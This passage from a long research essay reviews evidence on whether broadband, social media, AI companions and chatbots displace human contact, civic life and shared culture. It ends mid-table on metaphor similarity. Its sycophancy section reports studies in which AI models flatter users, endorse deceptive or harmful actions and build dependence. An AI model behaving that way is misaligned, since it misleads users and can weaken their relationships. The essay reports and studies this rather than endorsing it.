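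The estimate is too imprecise to show that a faster connection does this, and the true effect could be slightly negative. Apart from the overall index, the only measure with a significant effect was interest in politics. Before broadband arrived, that interest was higher in the badly connected areas than elsewhere, so part of the later fall there may have been a return to normal.

Bauernschuster and colleagues got more convincing results from a simpler comparison, which followed people across Germany as some of them got broadband and others did not. Those who got it went to the theatre and cinema a little more and volunteered a little more. The only measure on which they did less was socialising with friends and relatives, and that difference was not statistically significant. People whose lives were getting busier may have been more likely to order broadband, which would make its effects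 look better than they were. Voting records from East German municipalities avoid this problem. They show that a 10-point rise in the share of households able to get broadband could have lowered turnout by no more than about 0.2 points. Deutsche Telekom, which sells broadband, partly funded the research.

Geraci and colleagues suggest that the internet weakened British organisations but not German ones because Germans were already more active in associations in the early 2000s and used the internet differently. Germans went online more to keep in touch and follow public affairs, while Britons went online more to shop, play games and entertain themselves. With only two countries to compare, this explanation is little better than an informed guess. The studies' different periods do not explain the contrast, because the British decline was already visible between 2005 and 2008, the period that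 the German study covers.

Findings on politics are just as mixed. Geraci and colleagues cite studies in which fast internet lowered turnout in Britain and Germany. In Italy it initially reduced political engagement, which social media later revived. In Russia, the social network VK helped people organise the protests of 2011. Javanese villagers could do little with television except watch it, but people can use broadband to watch films or to recruit volunteers, so its effect on civic life may well change whenever they find a new use for it.

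### Leaving Facebook for a few weeks

Researchers can test the effects of social media by paying people to stop using it. The economist Hunt Allcott and three co-authors did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who left spent more time with friends and family, although they also watched more television alone. They reported slightly higher well-being, their views on policy became less polarised, and they knew less about the news. Geraci and colleagues read the result as evidence that Facebook takes time from meeting people face to face, a claim their own surveys could not test.

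*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week. The experiment therefore measures the effect of about five extra weeks away. Researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms, took part, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

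Staying away made almost no difference to how people felt about the other party, how far apart their views on policy were, whether they thought the election was legitimate, or whether they voted. The estimates were precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a sizeable effect. People did take part in politics less, mostly because they were no longer doing so online. Those who left Facebook also seem to have known less about general news and may have believed fewer false stories. Allcott and colleagues concluded, in a passage quoted by Nieman Lab (2024), that any polarising effect of Facebook is either small or takes longer than five weeks to build up.

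*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* covers the same pre-election weeks and reports how people felt. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, Facebook users who stayed away improved by 0.060 standard deviations and Instagram users by 0.041. The Facebook improvement would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and the Instagram figure is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested (Reason, 2025). Facebook and Instagram therefore worsened their users' mood at most slightly. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) suggests that giving up AI may do more for people's social lives.

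The volunteers were unusual people. Meta sent out more than 13 million invitations, and fewer than three in every thousand led to a participant. People who cannot imagine a month without Instagram would have ignored the invitation, and they may be the people the app affects most. The study also took place in autumn 2020, a poor time to look for a revival of social life because the pandemic had closed many of the places where people might have met.

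### Are people lonelier and less trusting than they were?

In a 2024 interview Putnam said that the trend he described in *Bowling Alone* had deepened over the following 25 years and that Americans had become more isolated. He is right about time spent alone, which rose from an average of 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019, before the pandemic, according to the American Time Use Survey. Using the same survey, the *World Happiness Report* (2025) found that about one American in four in 2023 had eaten every meal alone the previous day, 53 per cent more than in 2003.

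The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018, according to the General Social Survey. The Pew Research Center found 34 per cent again in 2023 and 2024, so the decline seems at least to have paused. In Denmark the share rose from 47 per cent in 1979 to 79 per cent in 2009, while Danes, like people in other rich countries, were buying televisions, computers and broadband. Technology may still have kept Danish trust lower than it would otherwise have been, but it cannot be the main influence on trust everywhere if trust can rise that far while people adopt it.

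Loneliness has not clearly risen with the time people spend alone. Gallup found that 20 per cent of Americans had felt lonely for much of the previous day in the late summer of 2024, down from 25 per cent in early 2021. In England, government surveys since 2013 have generally found that between 5 and 7 per cent of adults often or always feel lonely. The World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that about one person in six worldwide is lonely, and that the rate in low-income countries is roughly double the rate in high-income ones. If screens were the main cause of loneliness, one would expect the rate to be higher in high-income countries.

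Time alone is different from loneliness, and some of the people who eat by themselves are presumably content. But more time alone without more loneliness should still worry anyone who cares more about the survival of civic groups, such as choirs, than about how their former members feel, because people who don't feel lonely after they stop attending have less reason to come back.

### From fewer meetings to a weaker society

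The effects in these studies are moderate. If the British estimate holds over longer distances, moving a household from five kilometres away to beside the telephone exchange would lower its members' chance of taking part in an organisation by about 3.6 percentage points, or an eighth of the average. Putnam reported that attendance at club meetings in the United States fell by more than half in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Either most of that decline had other causes, as his own estimates imply, or television and the internet do harm that these studies miss.

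Studies that compare people with and without a technology would certainly miss some of its effect. Suppose ten singers who live near the telephone exchange get broadband and leave their choir, which then closes. The ten other members, who live further out, lose the choir too. A researcher who compares the two groups finds no difference and concludes that broadband did nothing. In the model of the emptying hall, most of the loss also fell on people who never wanted to leave. Olken avoids part of this problem because he counted the groups in whole villages, which may be one reason his effects are larger than the British ones. The problem is greater in the Facebook experiments, because a user who left for six weeks still had friends on Facebook, and the newspapers and political parties she dealt with had already adapted to it.

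The British and German studies also followed adults whose habits had formed before broadband came. Geraci and colleagues compared each person with her own earlier self, which can't show the effect on people who grew up with a fast connection, because they have no earlier period without one. Yet Putnam attributed the largest share of the American decline to younger generations replacing older ones. If a technology works mainly by shaping what children come to see as a normal evening, studies of their parents will detect little of its effect, and a five-week experiment will detect even less.

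The internet's long-term effects could also be less harmful than its immediate ones. In Italy, it first drew people away from politics, but they eventually found political uses for it. To measure the net effect over a lifetime in Britain, researchers would need to compare people who grew up with broadband to a similar group who grew up without it.

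## Are AI and virtual worlds replacing human contact?

A chatbot can hold a conversation without another person, so it can replace a friend as well as an evening out. Television also kept people at home, but it could not converse with them, and much of what broadband carried came from other people.

### How many people use AI for company?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of British adults in one sample had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Only 5 per cent used AI designed for companionship, while 68 per cent used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. The 2,028 people in the sample matched the census, but they had all signed up for an experiment with chatbots, so they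 may have been keener on AI than other Britons.

Figures for American teenagers' use of AI companions and chatbots vary widely. *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media report in which 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 12 per cent turned to chatbots for personal support. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions, since a teenager can role-play with a fictional character on a companion app without asking it for support.

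The apps' own user totals are larger still. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) repeats estimates from the Ada Lovelace Institute of 25 million users for Replika, more than 150 million for Snapchat's My AI and 660 million for Xiaoice. These totals may include anyone who tried the app once, so they are a poor guide to how many people rely on a companion.

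Companionship is a small part of what people use general AI assistants for. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, cited in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages, while practical guidance, information and writing made up more than three quarters.

Sorting uses in this way may undercount companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Only 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Some of this was role-play, and Character.AI attracts people who want characters to talk to, so the gap may not exist among people who use ChatGPT to write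 reports.

Virtual-reality worlds have drawn far fewer people than chatbots, although they once looked like the more probable route to a virtual life. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to show its commitment to them. A year later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's main virtual world, Horizon Worlds, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the jobs in the division that makes its headsets and shifted money towards smart glasses and other wearable devices. For now, people who want artificial company mostly type to a chatbot on a phone or laptop, and nearly all the good evidence on whether artificial company replaces human contact is about chatbots.

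### Relief that wears off by the next day

Talking to a chatbot makes people feel less lonely for a while, mainly because they feel heard. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points among those who talked to the chatbot and by about the same among those who talked to a stranger. It did not change significantly for the YouTube viewers, and it rose by 5 points for those who did nothing. The chatbot group had only 54 people and the stranger group 46, but a later experiment with 1,381 people supports the result. A friendly companion lowered loneliness by 9 points and a businesslike assistant by 2, while a program that could only help with grammar and sums did not lower it.

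The same researchers also had people talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Each session lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, but scores fell by only about 1 point from one day to the next, so most of the relief was gone by the next session. A control group that only answered a few questions about loneliness each day improved at least as fast over the week. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily questions caring.

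Longer experiments have found little lasting benefit from chatbots. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which psychologists there randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to a daily task for two weeks. Some texted a fellow first-year they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who chatted with Sam were in a better mood afterwards than those who wrote in a journal, but were no less lonely than them at the end of the two weeks.

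Sam's messages expressed empathy more often than the students' messages to one another. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the work, thinks the chats with Sam lacked the chance to give something back, since students responded in kind more often when texting a person. A simpler explanation is that the other student was someone they might meet in person. Li's co-author Elizabeth Dunn warns that students have many chances to make friends, and that a companion might do more for isolated people such as the elderly.

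In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 participants spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using the chatbot Replika or playing word games. Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, sense of belonging or how well people got on with others. People who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, but this is a correlation between two opinions held by the same person.

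These results suggest that companions don't cure loneliness, but also that using one for ten minutes a day doesn't quickly pull people away from their friends. People can still keep returning to a product that doesn't help them. Kirk and colleagues tested this with five versions of one AI model, which they made warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity at different strengths. The warmest version's replies strongly encouraged friendship, while the coldest version's replies were distant. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

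At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had talked to the warm versions were sadder when the conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Across the experiment, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependence. This pattern was more common among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version than among those who discussed politics with a cold one, by one person in every 11. Warmth had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, anxiety or depression.

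Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the warmth caused the attachment. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether using AI at all is good or bad, because the only people who did not talk to it regularly were in a separate study. The attachment was also modest. The measure of sadness differed by 6 points out of 100, and most participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

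### Does heavy use make people lonely?

Many press reports on AI and loneliness draw on a 2025 trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (anything, personal matters or impersonal ones). People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more than people who started with similar scores but used it less.

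But participants chose how long to talk, so the random assignment cannot show whether talking longer made them lonelier. A breakup in the second week, for example, could lead someone both to use the chatbot more and to feel lonelier. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. They all used ChatGPT, however, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether it caused these changes or something else did, such as the season.

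Random assignment does help compare voice with text, although this evidence is also weaker than it looks. After Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, people who used voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But using voice also led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can bias the comparison. The average participant used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with it.

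### What happened when ChatGPT users stopped

In the summer of 2026, Dora Zhao of Stanford and five co-authors instead took AI away from people who already used it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports their experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

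Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in the two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Overall mood and well-being did not change.

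The evidence on time spent socialising is less clear. Over the whole fortnight, people who had given up AI did not socialise for significantly longer than the others, but the gap grew as the days passed. They seem to have had more encounters before they spent many more hours in company. They did not work longer hours to make up for the missing help, but Zhao and colleagues do not report whether the group got as much done.

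The researchers think that AI can replace human contact even when nobody is looking for company. A man who wants to make his mother's soup might ask ChatGPT for a recipe. Without it, he would ring his mother, and they would soon talk about other things. Some participants described turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. But when Zhao and colleagues asked participants how their social lives had changed, only 7.7 per cent of answers mentioned this. About 19 per cent mentioned seeking more contact in general, 9 per cent having more free time or fewer distractions, and 42 per cent little or no change.

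Another result fits the idea that AI replaces the habit of asking friends better than the idea that it simply takes up people's evenings. The benefit of stopping did not depend on how long people used AI each day, though the heaviest users should have benefited most if lost time were the problem. The benefit was larger for people who had had their accounts longer, who may have lost more of that habit. This is only suggestive, because early adopters of ChatGPT probably differ from later ones in other ways.

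The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants knew the study was about giving up AI, and some may have decided to see more of their friends because of that. However, their reported mood did not improve, as it should have if they had just been giving rosy answers. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. As in the Facebook experiments, the people most attached to the product probably did not take part.

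It is also unclear why the difference in loneliness lasted. Two weeks later, people in the two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the difference in use was not significant among those who shared their ChatGPT records. They may have kept some new social habits after going back to AI, or they may not have fully gone back.

Despite these doubts, this is the best evidence so far that AI displaces some human contact. It concerns ordinary uses, which account for most chatbot use and which a policy aimed only at companion apps would not cover.

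### A friend who always agrees

Even if a chatbot takes no time away from friendships, it could still harm them by changing what people expect from one another. Researchers have focused on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone.

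An earlier version of the work, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The effects were larger when people only read about an imaginary quarrel, which suggests that people are harder to sway when a real relationship is involved. The experimenters recorded people's intentions just after a single conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

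Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer trial, which followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal problems in 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

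They saw no less of other people, however, and felt no less understood by them. People with the neutral chatbot felt clearly better understood by humans than by the AI, but flattery removed most of that gap. Real friends may have become a little disappointing because the AI now came close to making people feel as well understood. If so, people might start to withdraw from their friends after months or years, which a three-week trial could not detect.

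The two research groups disagree on one point. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person in a quarrel more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a neutral conversation did. This makes it harder to explain why people in the earlier experiments were less willing to make up. Part of the answer may be that Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that was freer to tell users they were wrong, in which case their results partly reflect the benefits of honest criticism.

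When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbot styles without labels, 55 per cent wanted to keep talking to the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best. Developers who train models on what users prefer therefore have a reason to make those models agreeable. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones did more to build relationships with users. In their experiment, a moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and the typical 2025 model was closer to that version than to the coldest one.

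### Who gains and who loses?

If AI companions mostly comfort people who have nobody else, they may do good even when they do not cure loneliness. They would do more harm if they kept such people from finding friends. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, of universities in Singapore, argue for the second possibility. They expect people with many friends to use a companion as a supplement, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation, while isolated people use it as a substitute and slowly lose the skills they would need to make friends.

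Something similar seems to have happened with the early internet. Robert Kraut and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon reported in 1998 that new internet users had become slightly lonelier. When the researchers returned to the same households a few years later, most of the harm had disappeared. In a second sample, internet use was associated with better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support. The researchers called this pattern "rich get richer". But an isolated person who joined a chat room in 1998 could at least meet other people there.

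The Singapore paper organises other researchers' findings into a framework and reports no new experiment, so its prediction still needs testing. The survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues supports part of that prediction. Users with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use the chatbot mainly for companionship. People who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, which suggests that why people use the chatbot matters more than how much they use it.

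When the journal published this survey in August 2026, Stanford University (2026) announced that users with limited social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The survey cannot show that the loneliness came after the chatbot use, because the researchers questioned each person only once. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots, just as people with headaches are more likely to take painkillers. Zhang and colleagues also found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship changed the link between having few friends and low well-being.

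For *Living with AI Companions*, some of the same researchers later surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of this group had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship at the end. Those most involved with chatbots at the end had lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for much of the difference.

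This study covered a year, much longer than any of the experiments, but it measured time with other people only in the second survey. It therefore cannot show whether users drifted away from their friends because of the chatbot or turned to it after they had drifted away. Involvement at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. More than 60 per cent of the original group did not reply, so people who were doing especially well or badly may be missing.

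The experiments give less support to the idea that isolated people are more easily harmed. In the three-week trial of flattery, the effects were no larger for people with weaker social networks. People who used AI for most of the day also did not benefit the most from stopping. But isolated people could still be harmed more overall, because they have more hours to fill. If each hour with a companion did everyone the same small amount of harm, people who spent more hours with it would suffer more.

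Isolated people may also have the most to gain from AI companions. SmarterArticles reports a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90 per cent of whom were lonely. Thirty students said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people Replika didn't help may have stopped using it beforehand, but thirty such reports are a good reason not to take AI companions away without offering an alternative. Even brief relief may be worth having for someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone.

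### From one person to a whole society

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects on each person can add up when hundreds of millions of people use AI. Suppose that 5 per cent of a country's adults are severely lonely, that loneliness follows a bell curve, and that AI raises everyone's loneliness score by 0.10 standard deviations, the same amount that stopping use lowered scores in the ChatGPT experiment. The share who are severely lonely would rise to about 6.1 per cent, which is more than half a million extra people in a country with 50 million adults. That would be a serious public health problem, but it would not put the country in danger of collapse, because about 94 per cent of adults would still not be severely lonely.

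This calculation may be too low, because it counts only the people who use AI. A mother whose child asks a chatbot about soup instead of calling her also loses the conversation, even if she never uses AI herself. The ChatGPT experiment, like the Facebook ones, could not measure such effects, because nobody asked the participants' relatives and colleagues to stop too. If a whole office or family stopped at once, each person would have more people to ask and more people asking them, so the effect could be considerably larger. It could also be smaller, if colleagues soon got tired of answering.

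*Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) argues that people carry habits from conversations with chatbots into conversations with one another, and that others then pick up these habits. Someone used to a chatbot's constant agreement might become a less patient friend, and her friends might become less patient in turn. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet. Her friends could also influence her in the other direction, since they can tell her that she is being unreasonable.

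Extrapolating to heavier use is also difficult. Most experiments gave people between five and fifteen minutes of AI a day, whereas the woman in the opening picture spends an hour with her companion every evening. Nobody knows whether harm rises in proportion to use. Heavier users might get bored, as people did with the warmest chatbots, or they might give up activities that ten minutes a day had never threatened. Several of these experiments also used models from 2023 or 2024, often with text alone and no memory of earlier conversations, and later companions may hold people's attention better. Like the broadband studies, the longer experiments followed people whose habits had already formed. A child who confides in a chatbot from the age of six might never learn to make friends, or might still learn at school.

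The researchers also measured loneliness, satisfaction and contact, but not whether people voted, volunteered, trusted strangers or served on committees. Personal contact and civic involvement can change independently. When broadband reached British homes, some people dropped out of organisations but saw their friends as often as before. AI could have the opposite effect, reducing small exchanges among relatives and colleagues while leaving groups such as choirs intact. It could also shrink those groups, if new members used to hear about them from colleagues they had asked about something else.

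## Is shared culture breaking apart or becoming more alike?

Friends who meet every week will have less to talk about if each has spent the week watching a series that nobody else has seen. Critics have feared this kind of fragmentation since cable television arrived, and AI makes it more pressing because software can now write the series. Other critics fear homogenisation, because hundreds of millions of people take words and ideas from a handful of AI models, which could make their essays, stories and opinions more alike. Researchers need to know how many people see the same things to test the first fear, and how similar different things are to test the second.

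### Why AI could seal off a subculture

The essay *The Future Is Weird* predicts that people will retreat into "walled gardens of bespoke content". It argues that because people differ in their genes and surroundings, different material best holds each person's attention. As software gets better at finding or making that material, people's viewing should diverge, and so should their values. The essay predicts that no unifying culture or cause will ever return, except perhaps through war, a threat of extinction or wireheading (stimulating the brain's pleasure circuits directly).

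Much of its evidence is about the time people already spend in digital worlds, such as the more than seven billion hours a month that players spend on the gaming platform Roblox. Long hours online do not yet show that people are retreating into separate worlds. Roblox players meet one another there, and a platform with more monthly users than the United States has inhabitants is itself part of common culture.

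A forum post about Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 better explains what has limited fragmentation. Talented writers and film-makers are scarce, and a small religious or political group cannot attract many of them. Its novels and films are therefore usually worse than mainstream ones, and members are drawn to mainstream work even when the group's own stories suit their beliefs better. Parents who want to keep out outside influences must also vet every book, find lessons for every subject and live near like-minded families. AI could remove all these limits. It could write thousands of novels that fit the group's beliefs and are as gripping as secular bestsellers, teach advanced calculus without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives.

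The post also explains why people might want such isolation and why it might last. If AI makes outside media more addictive and manipulative, parents will have good reason to fear it. Members of closed communities often have worse jobs and fewer contacts because of their isolation, but that would matter little if machines did the work and everyone had an income. And if medicine greatly extended human life, the elders who set the rules would never hand control to their grandchildren. The post argues that all this could happen even if AI never seizes power and people share its benefits widely.

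The main dispute is about what people would want. Optimists expect that members of such a community, given time and good information, would revise beliefs that conflict with the evidence. The post argues that most people would rather keep a belief central to who they are, and that anyone whose AI contradicts such a belief can switch to one that doesn't.

The point about scarce talent is plausible, but quality is only part of what draws people to mainstream culture. A teenager may watch a mediocre film because everyone in her class has seen it, and no private library can give her that shared experience. AI would also improve mainstream films, so the group's own films would face stronger competition. The argument is therefore strongest for communities that control whom their children meet as well as what they watch. Such a community would keep its own gatherings and stories, so most of the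 damage would be to its cooperation with outsiders.

### AI-made media in late 2026

So far, the supply of AI-made entertainment has grown much faster than its audience. The clearest figures come from the French music service Deezer, which uses software to detect AI-generated tracks. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. Yet these tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that bots probably play such tracks, and that there has been no sustained rise in listening to match the uploads. If fraud is still at its 2025 peak, people listening to AI tracks account for less than half a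 per cent of Deezer's streams.

People may listen to more AI music on other services, because Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it benefits when other services worry about AI music. Some people listen to AI music without realising it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of about 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey in eight countries, 74 per cent of people who stream music thought they had none. However, one track is a small part of a playlist of several hundred.

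AI-made music also need not divide people, since a million of them can listen to the same song. Fragmentation depends more on media generated for one person, and most of this is still being tested or planned. PYMNTS's *AI Turns Entertainment Into a Product of One* (2026) describes Kaon AI, a startup that has raised $60 million to generate a different story world for each viewer, and characters in the video game Fortnite that make up their replies to each player. Spotify is working on audio for individual listeners.

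*Google's Latest AI Idea Is a TV Channel* (Fike, 2026) reports that Google has applied for a patent on a television channel that could make viewers the stars of their own shows. In one example from the application, described in Blaze Media's *What if the star of every show was you?*, someone who has been watching cricket highlights might see himself in the stands, cheering for India. The application is still pending, and companies patent many things they never build.

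One prominent attempt to build an audience for AI video failed. OpenAI released Sora, an app for sharing short AI-generated videos, in September 2025 and announced its closure the following March, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale* (Barrington and Farid, 2026) argues that people quickly tired of the app, while *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) says it closed because it used too much computing power. Both may be right. The app earned about $2.1 million from purchases in total, and Barrington and Farid cite an estimate that generating the videos cost $15 million a day. But Sora's failure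 is weak evidence about entertainment made for a single viewer, because its users watched a public feed and could put one another in their videos.

Common audiences had changed unevenly long before any of this. The last episode of the American comedy M\*A\*S\*H drew about 106 million viewers in 1983, some 45 per cent of the population, and no scripted programme has matched it since. The audience for the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, grew from about 82 million in 1983 to almost 128 million in 2025, or from 35 to 37 per cent of the population, although Nielsen, which measures these audiences, now counts more viewing outside the home. Viewers have spread out across comedies and dramas but still gather for a live event, which each of them values more because so many others are watching.

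### Had American groups already grown apart?

If more choice divides a society, cable television and the internet should have pulled American groups' tastes apart. Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, tested this by asking how easily a computer could tell members of different groups from one another. For media, they used annual surveys in which thousands of people said which television programmes, films and magazines they had seen. They trained algorithms on 70 per cent of the respondents to guess, for example, whether a person came from the top or bottom quarter of incomes for that type of household, and then tested the algorithms on the other 30 per cent. They used equal numbers of rich and poor people, so blind guessing would be right half the time. For the best possible guesser,

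accuracy = ½ + ½ × *d*

where *d* is the distance between the groups. It is 0 when both groups have exactly the same mix of habits and 1 when no combination of habits occurs in both.

Bertrand and Kamenica repeated the test with purchases, time use, social attitudes and baby names. They also compared groups by education, sex, race and politics where the data allowed.

People's media habits identified their income group about 80 per cent of the time (*d* = 0.6), with no trend over time. Rich and poor remained about as easy to tell apart by their viewing, even though the number of television programmes changed substantially. The signs of wealth did change, and one of the most revealing brands was Grey Poupon mustard in 1992 and the iPhone in 2016. The iPhone alone identified a person's income group 70 per cent of the time.

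Bertrand and Kamenica suggest that more choice need not divide groups, because while each of two programmes may cater to one group, thousands of programmes let people follow individual tastes that have little to do with income or race. They also did not find men and women growing apart in their media or attitudes, a trend that *The Future Is Weird* treats as already under way.

Political attitudes were the main exception. People's answers on subjects such as religion, marriage and government spending correctly predicted whether they were liberal or conservative 68.5 per cent of the time in 1976 and 81 per cent in 2016. The accuracy of predicting race from purchases also rose, from about 79 per cent in 1992 to 87 per cent in 2016. The version of the paper later published in a journal still found overall stability, according to the American Economic Association's *Cultural division in the United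 States* (2023).

Bertrand and Kamenica's measure gives every difference equal weight. It showed almost no change in the distance between liberals' and conservatives' viewing from 2001 to 2009, even though the programmes that best separated the two groups changed. In 2001 they included college football and the sitcom *Will & Grace*, and by 2009 the top three were all on Fox News. A democracy probably suffers more when people get their news from different places than when they watch different comedies.

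The data end in 2016, before chatbots, and the method would also miss the kind of fragmentation that AI might bring. Suppose every American watched only a series that software had written for them alone. The algorithm could not use their viewing to tell rich from poor, so its accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The cultural gap between rich and poor would seem to have closed, even though no two people had watched the same programme.

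A researcher could instead detect that change by estimating the chance that two people picked at random have both seen the same programme. This chance is the square of the share of the population that watched it. About 20 per cent of all pairs of Americans had both seen the M\*A\*S\*H finale (0.45 × 0.45), and about 14 per cent had both seen the 2025 Super Bowl. When a programme's audience halves, the number of pairs who can talk about it falls by three quarters. Friends are more likely than random pairs to have seen the same programme, because they have similar tastes and recommend things to each other, but a recommendation only helps if the other person is able to watch the series.

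### Many writers, few models

Worries about homogenisation began with experiments in 2023 and 2024. In one, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes another, in which ChatGPT helped each person produce more ideas but made the group's ideas more alike, because it suggested similar ones to different people.

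In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) investigated where the variety is lost. They asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors on set topics and briefly explain each one. Some wrote without AI, some thought of their own metaphors but had AI help with the explanations, and the rest also received AI suggestions for the metaphors. The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored it by how close it was to the average of the others on the same topic. Higher scores mean the metaphors were more alike.

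| Writers | No AI | AI helps explain the writer's own idea | AI suggests the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.457 |
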